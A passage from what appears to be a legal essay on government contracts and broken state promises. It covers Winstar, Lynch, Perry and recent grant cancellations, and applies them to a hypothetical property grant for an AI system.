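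Two cases about teachers show how much can depend on wording. In 1937, the Supreme Court let Illinois reduce the annuities that an earlier law had set for retired teachers, holding that the law had only declared a policy. A year later, in the Indiana tenure case, the Court found a contract because the legislature had described the teachers' positions in terms of contracts throughout the law, and the teachers signed contracts with their schools.

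No court has considered a statute providing that "AI systems may own property," but under these cases it would almost certainly create no contract. The provision is a general rule, with no promise about the future and no requirement that AI systems do anything in return. According to Justia, courts have treated tax exemptions as gifts, repealable at will, when the beneficiaries did nothing to qualify except continue to exist. The Michigan salt makers lost even though they had built a business around a state's promise, so an AI system that had worked and saved in reliance on the law would probably lose too.

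A corporate charter is a contract, so the AI system might compare its legal capacity to a charter. The comparison is weak unless the state granted that capacity to a particular system as part of an exchange. Even if a court accepted it, *Providence Bank* would allow the state to tax the system's property. If the legislature repealed the ownership statute, AI systems might have a claim to keep what they already owned, as the railway company in *Greenwood* did, but they would lose the right to acquire more.

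### Why courts favor the government

In *Providence Bank*, Marshall reasoned that the whole community has an interest in keeping the power to tax, so it can insist that judges not presume the state has surrendered it. People who had no vote in year 0 will live with the sample grant for 30 years. If a legislature has to write the surrender plainly, its members know what they are voting for, and opponents can object before the vote. In *Winstar*, Souter added that the doctrine lets judges avoid a difficult constitutional question, because a court that finds a state never promised to give up a power need not decide whether the state could have done so. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing separately, thought the doctrine simply reflected what governments usually mean. A private party that promises to do something also implicitly promises not to make it impossible, but a government passes too many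 laws for anyone to assume it meant to make that second promise.

The obvious objection is that a government can obtain something valuable with a vague promise and then use the vagueness to avoid keeping it. The AI system cannot take back its drug design if a court later decides that "secure enjoyment" did not cover taxes. Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar point in *Winstar*, citing an 1878 case in which Charleston had borrowed money and then taxed its lenders by withholding part of their interest. The Supreme Court refused to allow this, calling a promise to pay "an absurdity" if the borrower could change its effect.

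Defenders of the doctrine answer that the other party can insist on clear words. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in *Winstar*, noted that the federal government had never lacked bidders, but those bidders may have charged more to cover the risk. A contractor that sees a one-in-ten chance of losing a $100 million benefit will want about $10 million extra, and the public will pay it. Souter warned that applying the doctrine too widely would raise the government's costs for this reason. The justices divided over whether it should apply when a contractor asks only for damages.

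The doctrine is easiest to defend when the other party can understand the risk and negotiate. An AI system capable of designing a drug could presumably read *Merrion* before signing a contract. If the legislature refused to state the tax promise plainly, the system might also infer that the legislature would probably not feel bound by it later. The doctrine is harsher on parties that had little say over the wording.

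### Three drafts of the tax promise

The following drafts assume that a US state signs the sample grant, and the predictions are inferences from the cases above. A vague version might read:

> The State recognizes the System's ownership of the Holding and guarantees its secure enjoyment for 30 years.

A court would probably allow the levy of 8 million dollars a year. The sentence does not mention taxes, and an owner can enjoy property securely while paying tax on it. The AI system would argue that the levy would eventually consume the whole holding, but the Providence Bank made essentially the same argument and lost.

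A clearer version would mention taxes:

> The System shall hold the Holding free from special taxes for 30 years.

This draft would probably defeat a levy that named AI systems, although the state could dispute the meaning of "special." Some American laws use "special tax" for a charge on land that benefits from a new road or sewer, but that meaning makes little sense for bonds and computing contracts. In California, however, a special tax is one whose revenue goes to a specific purpose, so a state could claim it had promised only to avoid taxes of that kind. If the legislature instead taxed everyone who held more than $50 million in computing contracts, the AI system would probably lose, because a tax on a type of property is arguably not special and the court would resolve that doubt for the state.

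An explicit version would borrow the language that worked in the 1962 bond promise:

> In return for the drug design, the State covenants with the System that for 30 years neither the State nor any city or county will tax the System, the Holding or its income more heavily than it would tax a corporation with the same property. The State gives up its power to tax to that extent. If a later law imposes such a tax, the State will pay the System an equal sum within 90 days.

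A court would very likely find that this surrendered the power to impose the levy, since a corporation with the same property would owe nothing. The state would then have to rely on other defenses. The draft does not need a second promise that the state will keep the first. Scalia thought it absurd to require one, but a cautious drafter might add it anyway.

Under a sovereign parliament, a promise to reimburse a tax may be easier to enforce than a promise not to impose it. In *Winstar*, however, Souter treated a rebate under a tax exemption as equivalent to blocking the tax, because the government ends up without the money either way. Replacing an exemption with a refund therefore would not avoid the unmistakability doctrine.

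Even the explicit draft would permit the tax on large holdings of computing contracts, because a corporation would owe it too. If AI systems owned nearly all such contracts, the state could tax them heavily without breaking its promise. The drafter could also prohibit any tax for which AI systems paid more than half the total. But if AI systems came to own a large share of the economy, that clause could exempt their holdings from ordinary taxes too, so a legislature would be reluctant to agree to it.

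The act that authorizes the agreement should be drafted as carefully as the agreement itself. Given *Home Telephone*, it should expressly allow the official to sign away this part of the taxing power, and given *Bowen*, it should not reserve a right to amend the terms.

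## The Winstar litigation

A company that signs an agreement with the federal government cannot use the Contracts Clause to strike down a later act of Congress, but it can sue for money. The largest test of that remedy followed the collapse of the American savings and loan industry in the 1980s. A single statute led to more than 120 lawsuits over broken federal promises, and the last suit ended in 2015.

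### The bargain

A savings and loan association, or thrift, takes deposits and lends the money to home buyers. Thrifts had made long-term mortgages at low fixed rates, and when market rates rose in the late 1970s they had to pay depositors more than the mortgages earned. About 435 of them failed between 1981 and 1983. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), a government agency, insured the deposits but could not afford to close every insolvent thrift. According to Justice David Souter's opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), FSLIC had $4.55 billion in reserves in 1985, and its parent agency, the Bank Board, estimated that closing the insolvent thrifts would cost $15.8 billion. Regulators therefore asked healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones.

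An invented example shows what the buyers wanted in return. A healthy thrift has $100 million in assets and owes its depositors $95 million, which leaves $5 million of capital to absorb losses. A failing thrift owes its depositors $50 million, but its mortgages would sell for only $40 million. The merged thrift would have $140 million in assets and $145 million in debts, so it would be insolvent on its first day.

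Regulators let the buyer record the missing $10 million as an asset called "supervisory goodwill." The merged thrift could then report capital of $5 million on assets of $150 million, or 3.3 percent, just above the 3 percent minimum in force from 1982. Goodwill is ordinarily what a buyer pays for a company's reputation and customers, but here it was the shortfall in the failing thrift's accounts.

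The arrangement also produced paper profits. Borrowers would repay the full $50 million on mortgages worth $40 million, and the buyer could record that $10 million gain over about seven years, or $1.4 million a year. It could write off the goodwill over as many as 40 years, at $250,000 a year. It would therefore report about $1.2 million a year in extra profit for seven years, then small losses for the next 33. The Congressional Research Service's *Savings and Loan Goodwill Cases on Remand* describes 30 or 40 years of favorable accounting as what attracted investors.

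Glendale Federal, a profitable California thrift, had a net worth of $277 million in 1981, when it agreed to take over a Florida thrift whose debts exceeded its assets by $734 million. Without counting goodwill from the merger as an asset, Glendale would have become insolvent by about $460 million. Glendale's accountants estimated that liquidating the Florida thrift would have cost FSLIC about $800 million, even after FSLIC sold the thrift's assets.

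### The 1989 act

The crisis got worse, and by 1988 FSLIC itself was insolvent by more than $50 billion. Congress responded with the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA), which abolished FSLIC and required every thrift to hold core capital of at least 3 percent of its assets. Goodwill no longer counted toward that capital, apart from a partial allowance that ended by 1995. In the invented example, the merged thrift's capital would drop from $5 million to minus $5 million. More than 500 thrifts reported failing at least one of the new requirements.

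Congress knew it was undoing agreements. One opponent complained of "changing the rules in the middle of the game," and Representative Henry Hyde warned that courts might well treat the agreements as contracts. Supporters replied that the regulators had made bad deals and that Congress had to be free to correct them. The House defeated two amendments that would have given the buyers some protection.

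Three buyers' claims reached the Supreme Court. Glendale had survived by raising private capital. Investors had formed Winstar Corporation to buy a thrift in Minnesota, and the Statesman Group had taken over four thrifts in Florida and Iowa. Regulators later seized and liquidated both companies' thrifts.

### Four opinions

Seven of the nine justices held the government liable, but they disagreed about why. Souter wrote the main opinion, which Justices John Paul Stevens and Stephen Breyer joined in full and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined in part.

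Souter began with what the government had promised. Glendale's main agreement did not mention goodwill, but it incorporated a resolution and letters that did. The government argued that these documents only described the rules in force at the time. Souter found this implausible, because capital rules changed often (three times in 1982 alone) and Glendale's survival would have depended on their staying the same.

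He read the regulators' promise as a commitment that the government would bear the loss if the law changed, not that Congress would leave the law alone. He borrowed an example from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote that a person who promises rain tomorrow cannot control the weather but takes the risk of a dry day. Enforcing this kind of promise does not block any sovereign power. FIRREA still applied to Glendale, which had to hold the real capital the act required, and Congress still got a safer insurance fund, but the government had to pay for the loss the change caused.

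For Souter, this meant that the unmistakability doctrine did not apply. It also answered the government's argument that regulators cannot bargain away a reserved power, since these regulators had not bargained one away. He accepted that some claims for money, such as a claim for a tax refund, do block a sovereign power. He put a contract to buy food for the army at the other extreme, since nobody would expect the supplier to show an unmistakable promise before claiming payment.

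The government's last argument was the sovereign acts doctrine, which had defeated the silk buyer in *Horowitz*. The doctrine dates from the 1860s. In one early case, a supplier of army rations faced higher costs after Congress made paper money legal tender. The Court of Claims awarded him nothing, reasoning that the United States as a contractor was "not responsible for the United States as a lawgiver." Souter divided the defense into two steps:

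1. The act must be public and general, so that its effect on the government's own contracts is incidental to some broader purpose. An act that relieves the government of a substantial part of its own obligations does not qualify, even if it is written in general terms and serves the public.
2. If the act qualifies, the government gets only the excuse that a private contractor would have. It must show that the new law made performance impossible, that both sides had assumed no such law would come, and that the contract did not put the risk on the government.

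The government's defense failed at the first step because Congress had expected FIRREA to cancel the goodwill agreements. It failed at the second because both sides could foresee changes in the capital rules, and the agreements assigned the risk of those changes to the government. O'Connor did not join the part of the opinion that applied the first step.

In a separate opinion, Breyer doubted that the earlier unmistakability cases had created a special rule for ordinary contracts. Suppose the government sells surplus oil while both sides know that a pending environmental law could stop the shipment. If a private seller would have borne that risk in the same circumstances, Breyer thought the government should too. He agreed that a government is less likely than a company to promise protection from new laws, but he treated that as evidence of what the parties meant, which a court should weigh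 with the other evidence.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas, reached the same result for different reasons. He thought Souter's category of risk-shifting promises would cover nearly every contract, because any party who breaks a contract has to pay damages. He applied the unmistakability doctrine and found that the thrifts had satisfied it, because they had bargained for favorable regulation and the government would have promised nothing if it could withdraw that regulation at will. Scalia accepted that people must follow the rules strictly when they deal with the government, but he thought a contractor who had done so once did not have to do so again.

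Chief Justice William Rehnquist dissented, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg joined most of his opinion. He argued that because the unmistakability doctrine helps a court decide what a contract promises, the court must decide whether the doctrine applies before it considers the effect of awarding damages. He also thought Souter's approach would let lawyers easily get around the doctrine. Under that approach, he argued, the St. Louis street railways, which had failed to stop a new tax in 1908, could have claimed an implied promise of stable taxes and asked for damages. Souter answered that this would still have been a claim for a tax refund.

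Rehnquist had a point that Souter's line is hard to draw. If a court had ordered the government to make up the thrifts' missing capital, the result would have come close to exempting them from the act. But his reading of the agreements is less convincing. He thought the government might have promised favorable treatment only until the law changed, which would still have been useful to a thrift in trouble. But Glendale was not in trouble, and on this reading it would have taken on a $734 million deficit in return for treatment Congress could withdraw the next day.

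### What had a majority

No opinion had five votes on the contested points of law.

| Question | Souter, Stevens, O'Connor, Breyer | Scalia, Kennedy, Thomas | Rehnquist, Ginsburg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the government liable? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does the unmistakability doctrine apply to these claims for damages? | No | Yes, and the thrifts satisfied it | Yes, and they did not |
| Was FIRREA a public and general act? | No (O'Connor took no position) | Not decided | Yes (Rehnquist only) |
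| Does the sovereign acts doctrine excuse the government? | No | No | Yes (Rehnquist only) |

Souter's best-known idea, that a promise to bear the risk of legal change falls outside the unmistakability doctrine, had four votes. The other five justices applied the doctrine, so a contractor who relies on Souter's reasoning alone is taking a chance. Wording that would satisfy Scalia is safer, because the seven votes for liability came from his group and Souter's.

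The sovereign acts doctrine is even less settled. Only three justices adopted the rule that an act is not public and general if it substantially relieves the government of its own contracts. Four agreed that a foreseeable change in the law does not excuse the government when it has accepted the risk. Scalia's group said only that the government cannot rely on the doctrine after setting out to cancel the essential bargain.

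The wording of each contract also mattered. Souter distinguished an earlier case that a thrift had lost because its agreement let the government change the capital rules without owing the thrift anything.

### From liability to payment

The Supreme Court held the government liable but left the amount of damages to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most contract claims against the United States. The U.S. Department of Justice counted 122 original cases, in which the plaintiffs sought $30 billion. After losing in 1996, the department filed papers in February 1998 contesting about 40 other cases, according to the Federalist Society's *Recent Developments in Goodwill Litigation* (1998). By then the trial over Glendale's damages had lasted a year.

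Most plaintiffs wanted expectation damages, which for a bank means lost profits. They had to show that the breach had caused the loss, that the parties could have foreseen it, and that the amount was reasonably certain. Goodwill earned nothing itself, but it let a thrift hold more loans. With a 3 percent capital minimum, $100 million of goodwill could in theory support $3.3 billion of loans. Raising the assumed profit on those loans by a tenth of a percentage point would add $3.3 million a year to the claim. The court also had to judge which loans the thrift would have made during a property slump and how many borrowers would have defaulted.

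Glendale could not prove its lost profits. In 1999 the trial judge instead awarded it about $909 million, more than half of it as restitution, which makes a party that breaks a contract give up the benefit it received. The judge reasoned that Glendale had saved the government the cost of closing the Florida thrift. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, set the award aside in 2001 because this saving was too speculative. According to FindLaw, interest rates fell after the merger and Glendale returned to profit, so the loss it took on in 1981 never fully materialized.

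Glendale ultimately won reliance damages, which cover what a party lost by relying on the promise. The appeals court upheld that award in August 2004, fourteen years after Glendale sued. Most accounts put it at $381 million, while American Banker's *Ruling on Supervisory Goodwill* gives $384.1 million. California Federal, another large thrift, also sought lost profits but received only about $23 million, for the cost of raising new capital. The U.S. Court of Federal Claims used a similar measure in a 2005 case involving Bank of America, counting the dividends and transaction costs the bank had paid to replace its goodwill with real capital.

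Anchor Savings Bank did better because it could identify a specific business it had lost. Jones Day (2009), which represented Anchor, reports that the act forced the bank to sell its East Coast branches and a profitable mortgage subsidiary, Residential Funding Corporation. The subsidiary stayed profitable under its new owner, so the court could use its actual results as evidence of what Anchor would have earned. Anchor won $356 million. The court later added $63.2 million, bringing the total to $419.6 million, in what Jones Day's *Anchor obtains additional damages stemming from savings and loan crisis of 1980's* (2015) calls the last remaining Winstar case.

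Glendale's and Anchor's awards were among the largest, and together they came to about $800 million, less than 3 percent of the $30 billion that all the plaintiffs had sought. Some thrifts got nothing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Appropriate Source for Payment of Judgments and Settlements* concluded that the money should come from a fund that had taken over FSLIC's debts. That conclusion does not settle whether Congress could have withheld the money.

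An AI system suing over the sample grant would find its loss easier to prove, because bonds have a market price and a levy has a known amount. For the computing contracts, the cost of replacing the processing time would be much easier to prove than the profits the system would have made by using it.

### A tax change aimed at the contracts

FIRREA regulated a whole industry. In 1993 Congress passed a much narrower tax law that affected some of the same kinds of agreements.

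Centex, a Texas homebuilding company, and an affiliate took over four insolvent thrifts in December 1988. FSLIC agreed to cover the losses when the thrifts sold bad assets, and the tax law of the time let the thrifts deduct those losses as well. If a thrift had a loan on its books at $100 and sold it for $60, FSLIC paid the $40 difference, tax-free, and the thrift could still deduct a $40 loss. At a tax rate of 35 percent, the deduction saved it another $14. Regulators used these savings to attract buyers. The 1993 law, known as the Guarini amendment after the congressman who proposed it, ended the deduction for losses that FSLIC had covered and applied retroactively to March 1991.

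In *Centex Corp. v. United States* (2005), the Federal Circuit upheld an award of about $55 million. The government had not promised to keep the tax rules unchanged, but every contract includes an implied duty not to destroy the benefits the other side reasonably expected from it. The court held that the government breached this duty by taking those benefits back through legislation aimed at the agreements. It also rejected the sovereign acts defense because a law with that target was not public and general.

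*Centex* is hard to reconcile with Souter's remark about tax refunds, because the company received money in place of a tax benefit that Congress had removed. Souter may have been thinking of a taxpayer seeking exemption from an ordinary tax, whereas the Guarini amendment affected hardly anyone except the government's own contract partners.

In 1997 the Federal Circuit had upheld a broader charge. Electric utilities had bought uranium enrichment from the government at agreed prices. In 1992 Congress required utilities to help pay for cleaning up the enrichment plants, in proportion to how much of the service they had used. Yankee Atomic, one of the utilities, argued that this raised the price after the sale. The court disagreed, partly because the charge also applied to utilities that had bought the enriched uranium from someone else, so it did not target the government's contracts. The court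 also found no unmistakable promise that Congress would never impose such a charge.

The two cases suggest that a careful Congress would impose the year 6 levy on every large user of processing time, including companies that had never dealt with the government. Such a levy would resemble the uranium charge, while a tax only on AI systems that hold federal agreements would resemble the Guarini amendment.

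### Getting the payment back

Glendale had failed to win restitution, but two oil companies that had paid in cash succeeded. In 1981 they paid the government $156 million for leases to explore for oil and gas off North Carolina. The leases referred to existing law, which set a timetable for approving exploration plans. In 1990 Congress passed an act that barred approval for at least 13 months while a panel studied the environmental risks. Officials said they would follow the act, and the companies sued to get their money back.

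The Supreme Court ruled for the oil companies by eight votes to one in *Mobil Oil Exploration & Producing Southeast v. United States* (2000). The government argued that the companies had lost nothing, because North Carolina's objections might have stopped the drilling anyway. Breyer, writing for the majority, replied that this was irrelevant to restitution, because a party that abandons a contract must return what it received, whether or not the contract would have made money for the other side. Stevens dissented because he thought the government's delay was too minor a breach to justify a full refund.

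If the AI system could not prove what it had lost, it could seek restitution instead. The government could not meaningfully return a drug design, because it would still know how to make the drug, so it would have to pay what the design was worth. That value is harder to establish than a cash payment of $156 million. Experts would argue about how much a company would have paid for the design in year 0 and whether human researchers would soon have found it anyway. A drafter could avoid this argument by stating an agreed value in the contract.

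### The levy in money

Suppose Congress had made the sample grant and then imposed the levy of $8 million a year. No court has applied *Winstar* to an AI system, so what follows is an inference and assumes the system can sue.

Later payments are worth less than earlier ones. If money earns 5 percent a year, a dollar due in ten years is worth about 61 cents today. On that basis the 24 payments are worth about 110 million dollars in year 6:

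> 8 × (1 − 1.05⁻²⁴) ÷ 0.05 ≈ 110 (millions of dollars)

This is more than the holding, so the system would need other income to pay the levy to the end. Without it, the treasury would collect only 100 million dollars in present value before the holding ran out.

An immediate award of 110 million dollars would cancel everything the treasury expected to gain, but delay would let it keep part of that gain. The United States normally owes no interest on a contract claim for the period before judgment, unless the contract or a statute provides for it. Suppose the system waited as long as Glendale, and the court ruled 14 years after the levy began. The system would by then have paid 112 million dollars, and the ten remaining payments would be worth about 62 million, so the award would be 174 million. In year 6 terms, that is worth only about 88 million. The treasury would have gained more than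 20 million dollars by breaking the contract, even after losing the lawsuit. A clause providing for interest would remove that gain.

The legal basis for the claim is less certain than the arithmetic. Damages equal to the levy would in effect refund a tax, so both Souter and Scalia would require unmistakable terms. An express promise about special taxes would probably be enough for Scalia. If the wording fell short, *Centex* might help, provided the levy was plainly aimed at systems that held federal agreements. A drafter should not count on *Centex*, because the implied duty it relies on gives much weaker protection than an express promise to pay.

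### Motives that damages do not reach

Even prompt and full damages remove only one reason for breaking the agreement, which is to raise revenue, since the legislature would have to hand back what it gained from the levy. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) points out that a government contract puts a fiscal cost on later legislatures, while a statute that requires a supermajority for repeal puts a political cost on them. The fiscal cost here is small. The federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, so it takes in $110 million roughly every 12 minutes. A legislature that had promised voters to be tough on AI systems might think the damages well worth paying.

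The prospect of damages may not stop a legislature that acts out of fear. Congress passed FIRREA despite Hyde's warning about contracts, to deal with a crisis that cost the public an estimated $140 billion by 1995. Souter conceded that damages might deter needed regulation by making it more expensive, but he thought the government had accepted that cost when it made the agreements. In the thrift cases, at least, the prospect of damages does not seem to have deterred Congress much.

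An exclusion law would give the government its best chance of avoiding payment altogether. Because it would apply to every AI system, and most of them might have no contract with the government, its effect on the sample grant could be incidental, and a court might accept the law as public and general. The AI system would then have to win at Souter's second step by showing that such a law was foreseeable and that the government had accepted the risk. Foreseeability is easy to show, since people were already arguing about AI rights in year 0. Whether the government accepted the risk depends on the contract, which should state that the government will pay if any later law, including one about safety, stops the system from owning its holding.

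Congress could not avoid that clause just by declaring it unenforceable. Souter wrote that the sovereign acts doctrine would give the government no defense if a statute made a government contract, or a whole class of them, unenforceable. Scalia left slightly more room, noting that the Court had once suggested that some "paramount power" might cancel even a debt, but he rejected the idea for laws meant to limit ordinary commercial risks. An exclusion law passed after AI systems had caused serious harm would not fit that description, so the government would have a better argument than it had against the thrifts.

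## Whether Congress can refuse to pay

If a company loses a contract case and doesn't pay, the winner can ask a court to seize its bank account, but nobody can seize money from the US Treasury. To collect from the federal government, an AI system would need permission to sue, a court with the power to hear its case, and an appropriation to cover the judgment. Congress provided all three by ordinary statutes, which it can repeal.

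### From a claim to a check

The Tucker Act of 1887 permits suits against the government by waiving its sovereign immunity for several kinds of money claims, including those based on "any express or implied contract with the United States." Large claims go to the Court of Federal Claims, which heard the thrifts' cases. Its judges serve 15-year terms rather than for life. They can award money but can rarely order an agency to do anything else.

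The Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay even a court judgment unless Congress has appropriated the money. For about a century, most winning plaintiffs had to wait for Congress to fund their judgments. In 1956 Congress created the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for judgments that no other appropriation covers. The fund could pay only judgments of up to $100,000 until Congress removed the cap in 1977.

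Before the fund was created in 1956, claimants usually went unpaid if Congress did nothing. Now Congress has to pass a new law to stop a payment, which takes both houses and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

Congress has rarely refused to pay a judgment. In *Glidden Co. v. Zdanok* (1962), Justice John Marshall Harlan cited a 1933 study that found only 15 refusals in 70 years. But the study counted only people who had won a judgment, and Congress can also stop a claim before judgment.

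### The soldiers' insurance

During the First World War, the government sold soldiers cheap life and disability insurance, and more than 4.6 million people applied before the armistice. By June 1933, it had paid out almost $4.2 billion more than it had collected in premiums. Congress had passed the Economy Act that March to cut spending, and a thirteen-word clause in the act's long section on veterans' benefits repealed all laws on one type of this insurance. Two beneficiaries sued for payment, but the lower courts dismissed their cases, ruling that Congress had withdrawn its consent to such suits.

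The Supreme Court reversed those decisions in *Lynch v. United States* (1934). Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for the Court that Congress could reduce or end veterans' pensions because they were gifts, but that the soldiers had paid premiums for their insurance, so their policies were contracts, which the Fifth Amendment protects as property. He held that Congress could not cancel them to save money, even in a depression. He left an exception for laws within the "federal police power or some other paramount power," a phrase that Justice Scalia recalled in *Winstar*.

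The sample grant resembles the insurance, because the AI system paid for it with a drug design.

Brandeis then explained how Congress could have avoided paying. The government's consent to be sued is a privilege that Congress can withdraw at any time, even if it was given "for a pecuniary consideration." So an AI system could not buy a permanent right to sue the government. Brandeis added that withdrawing every remedy would not necessarily repudiate the debt, because Congress could still choose to pay it.

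The beneficiaries won because Congress had tried to abolish their contractual rights, which it could not do, and had not mentioned lawsuits. The government suggested that the repeal should at least count as withdrawing its consent to be sued. Brandeis rejected this because Congress might not have wanted to close the courts to people whose contracts were still valid. If the Economy Act had only barred courts from hearing these claims, the beneficiaries would probably have lost.

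They also had political support. In March 1934, before the Court ruled, Congress restored payment for some of the claims over the president's veto.

### The gold bonds

John Perry owned a $10,000 government bond issued in 1918, which promised repayment in gold coin "of the present standard of value." In June 1933 Congress declared such clauses void and allowed borrowers, including the government itself, to repay the same number of dollars in any legal currency. The following January, President Franklin Roosevelt reduced the gold content of the dollar from 25.8 grains to about 15.24. Perry demanded enough new dollars to equal the promised gold:

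> 10,000 × 25.8 ÷ 15.238 ≈ 16,931 dollars

In *Perry v. United States* (1935), a bondholder sued after the Treasury offered him $10,000 in currency instead of honoring his bond's promise to pay in gold. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes of the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had acted unconstitutionally when it voided that promise. Congress could regulate the currency, and on the same day the Court let it void gold clauses in private contracts. But the Constitution also lets Congress borrow "on the credit of the United States," and Hughes reasoned that this credit would be an "illusory pledge" if a later Congress could change the terms. He also cited the Fourteenth Amendment, which says the validity of the public debt "shall not be questioned."

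Perry still recovered nothing. Damages for breach of contract cover only actual loss, so Hughes asked what gold coin would have been worth to Perry if the Treasury had paid him in it. Congress had validly restricted gold exports, and there was no free market for gold at home. Perry could have used the coin only as ordinary money, so Hughes compared it with what $10,000 in paper would buy. Perry had not shown any loss of buying power, and consumer prices were about a tenth lower than in 1918. The Court of Claims could not award a token sum either.

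The weakness in this reasoning is that the government had itself removed the market in which Perry's gold would have been worth more. Justice Harlan Stone, who supplied the fifth vote against Perry, made much the same point. He thought the Court should not have gone on to say that Perry had an inviolable right, since hearing this did Perry no good. The four dissenters, led by Justice James McReynolds, thought the decisions would allow the government to confiscate property and repudiate its debts. Eight of the nine justices therefore thought Congress had no power to cancel the gold clause, but a majority left Perry without a remedy.

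The amount at stake probably influenced the result. About $12 billion in federal bonds with gold clauses were outstanding. Paying them all at Perry's rate would have cost an extra $8.3 billion, when the total federal debt was about $28.5 billion. Roosevelt had drafted a radio address explaining why he would not comply if the government lost. Stone noted that Congress could withdraw the right to sue on gold clauses, and in August 1935 it did so for suits filed after that year.

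### A valid debt that nobody can collect

*Lynch* and *Perry* are consistent because both distinguish the government's duty to pay from a claimant's ability to enforce it. Congress cannot cancel the duty merely to save money, but it can bar people from suing for payment. Even then, Hughes wrote, the obligation remains "binding upon the conscience of the sovereign."

The duty still has some practical value. A later Congress can reopen the courts without creating a new debt. Hughes also observed that an international tribunal with jurisdiction could enforce a government's promise. But a creditor who needs the money now may get nothing from either.

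Congress may find it harder to avoid paying for property that it seizes. Brandeis thought sovereign immunity covered constitutional claims as well as contracts. But in *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. Los Angeles County* (1987), the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution itself requires a remedy when a government takes property. If Congress provided no compensation, a court might let the owner recover the property, as *United States v. Lee* (1882) suggests. The government had taken Robert E. Lee's estate at Arlington, Virginia, during the Civil War, and his son sued the officers who held it. The Court upheld his right to recover the land from them, and Congress then bought it from him for $150,000.

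A claimant against Congress, like a claimant against a state, is therefore safer holding property than relying on a promise of payment.

### Insurers who were promised more than $12 billion

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created new markets for health insurance, and insurers had to set prices without knowing how sick their customers would be. The government agreed to share the risk from 2014 to 2016. Insurers whose costs were well below a target paid the government, and those whose costs were well above it received payments. Suppose an insurer's target was $100 million and its costs were $110 million. The government would pay half of the costs between $103 million and $108 million and 80 percent of the remaining $2 million, for a total of $4.1 million.

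Far more insurers lost money than made it, so the payments coming in covered only a small part of what the government owed. In each of the three years, Congress barred the responsible agency from using its main accounts to make up the difference. The government argued that this cancelled the debt.

The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. Congress had not repealed its obligation to pay more than $12 billion, according to a law firm's summary of the ruling, Gibson Dunn's *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020). The act provided that the government "shall pay," and Justice Sonia Sotomayor found that this created a debt whether or not Congress had appropriated the money. The spending bans blocked certain sources of money but did not repeal the debt. The insurers could sue under the Tucker Act without proving a contract because the statute required payment, according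 to Willamette Law Online's *Maine Community Health Options v. United States* (2020). Justice Samuel Alito objected that Congress had never expressly given them a right to sue.

The insurers collected from the Judgment Fund even though Congress had refused to fund the program, which shows how much protection a standing appropriation can give. But Congress had not closed the court to their claims or barred the fund from paying them. If it had explicitly done either, the case would have been much harder to win.

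The money also came too late for some of the insurers. The *Joint Status Report* (2020) lists Land of Lincoln Mutual Health as a party to the litigation. Illinois regulators had taken it over in 2016, four years before the ruling.

### Cancelled grants in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 federal agencies began cancelling large numbers of grants that no longer matched the new administration's priorities. Most of these decisions came from the executive branch, so they did not directly test Congress's power to refuse payment. But they led the Supreme Court to restrict where recipients could sue.

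The U.S. Education Department cancelled more than 100 teacher-training grants, and eight states sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets ordinary federal courts set aside unlawful agency decisions. A judge temporarily blocked the cancellations and ordered the department to keep paying. In *Department of Education v. California* (2025), five Supreme Court justices suspended that order. They thought the states were probably trying to enforce contracts to pay money, a claim that would belong in the Court of Federal Claims. Justice Elena Kagan, one of the four who disagreed, called the majority's reasoning "at the least under-developed, and very possibly wrong."

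Four months later, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court split a case about cancelled medical research grants in two, with Justice Amy Coney Barrett casting the deciding vote on each part. An ordinary court could hear the challenge to the agency's guidance about which research to fund, but only the Court of Federal Claims could hear claims about the cancelled grants.

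Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that researchers might win both cases and still not get their grants back. The Court of Federal Claims generally cannot reinstate a grant, and she doubted that it could award damages to people who claimed a breach of federal law rather than of a contract. It also cannot hear a claim while another court is considering a case on substantially the same facts, so some claimants might have to bring one suit after the other. Barrett replied that if the court found a breach, it could award relief. Both orders were temporary and came before the ordinary appeals were complete.

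In 2026 many judges followed these orders. Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *District court erred when it ordered restoration of government grants* (2026) reports that an appeals court rejected an order restoring specific grants. Riley's *EPA Beats States' $7B Solar Grant Cancellation Suit In Wash* (2026) reports that in June a judge in Washington State decided she could not hear several states' challenge to the cancellation of a $7 billion solar program.

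Claims for money have made some progress. In *112 Genesee Street, LLC v. US* (Moore, 2026), the Federal Circuit let more than 300 restaurants and other businesses continue a suit for relief grants they had not received. PubKGroup reports that in April the Court of Federal Claims refused to dismiss a suit by hundreds of contractors for the US Agency for International Development, who alleged that the government had ended their contracts in bad faith. Neither ruling awarded money, and both groups still had to prove their cases.

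Other courts limited future cancellations. In July a federal judge in Massachusetts held that agencies could not cancel existing grants just because their priorities had changed, but National Law Review's *No Take-Backs* (2026) notes that she did not reinstate any funding. In November the Supreme Court left in place an order protecting some researchers whose grants the government had cancelled for the viewpoints they expressed. Legal 500's *DEI-Related Grant Terminations Remain Blocked After Supreme Court Declines To Review* (2026) explains that their free speech claims could stay in an ordinary court, while contractual claims still belonged in the Court of Federal Claims.

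A dispute over climate grants is closer to the sample grant because Congress has since repealed the statute that authorized them. Congress authorized $20 billion in grants to nonprofits in 2022, and the Environmental Protection Agency tried to cancel the awards under the next administration. *EPA climate grants* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the government asked the Supreme Court in November to decide whether a repealed statute can support a court order protecting the grants. By December 3 the Court had not said whether it would hear the case. The recipients still had a court order against cancellation, but their money remained frozen under a separate agreement.

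The AI system's signed agreement would be a clearer contract than many of these grants. That would help the system win damages, but it would also make it harder to persuade an ordinary court to stop the breach before it caused harm.

### Treaty promises to Native nations

The insurers and thrifts had lawyers, lobbyists and a court that could already hear their claims. The United States also made long-term promises to Native nations, and it broke those promises when most members of those nations could not vote.

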